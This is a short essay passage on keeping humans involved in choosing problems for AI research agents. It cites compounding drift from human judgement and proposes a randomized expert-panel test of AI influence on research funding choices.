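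Chen and colleagues found that agents given a human idea as a starting point did no better than agents that chose their own. This seems to count against the proposal, but people had already chosen the ten problems and the benchmarks, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when AI makes those choices too. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* argues that small departures from human judgement add up when agents work alone. An agent that matches a good researcher's choice 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of doing so 20 times in a row.

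People who control funding have their own biases, as Open Philanthropy's admission about its evaluators shows. Experts who use AI to read papers and draft proposals may also pick up its biases without noticing. To test for AI's influence, a funder could randomly divide experts into two panels, let only one use AI, and ask both to rank the same broad field of problems. If the panel with AI kept leaving out problems that the other ranked highly, the funder could set aside some money for those problems.
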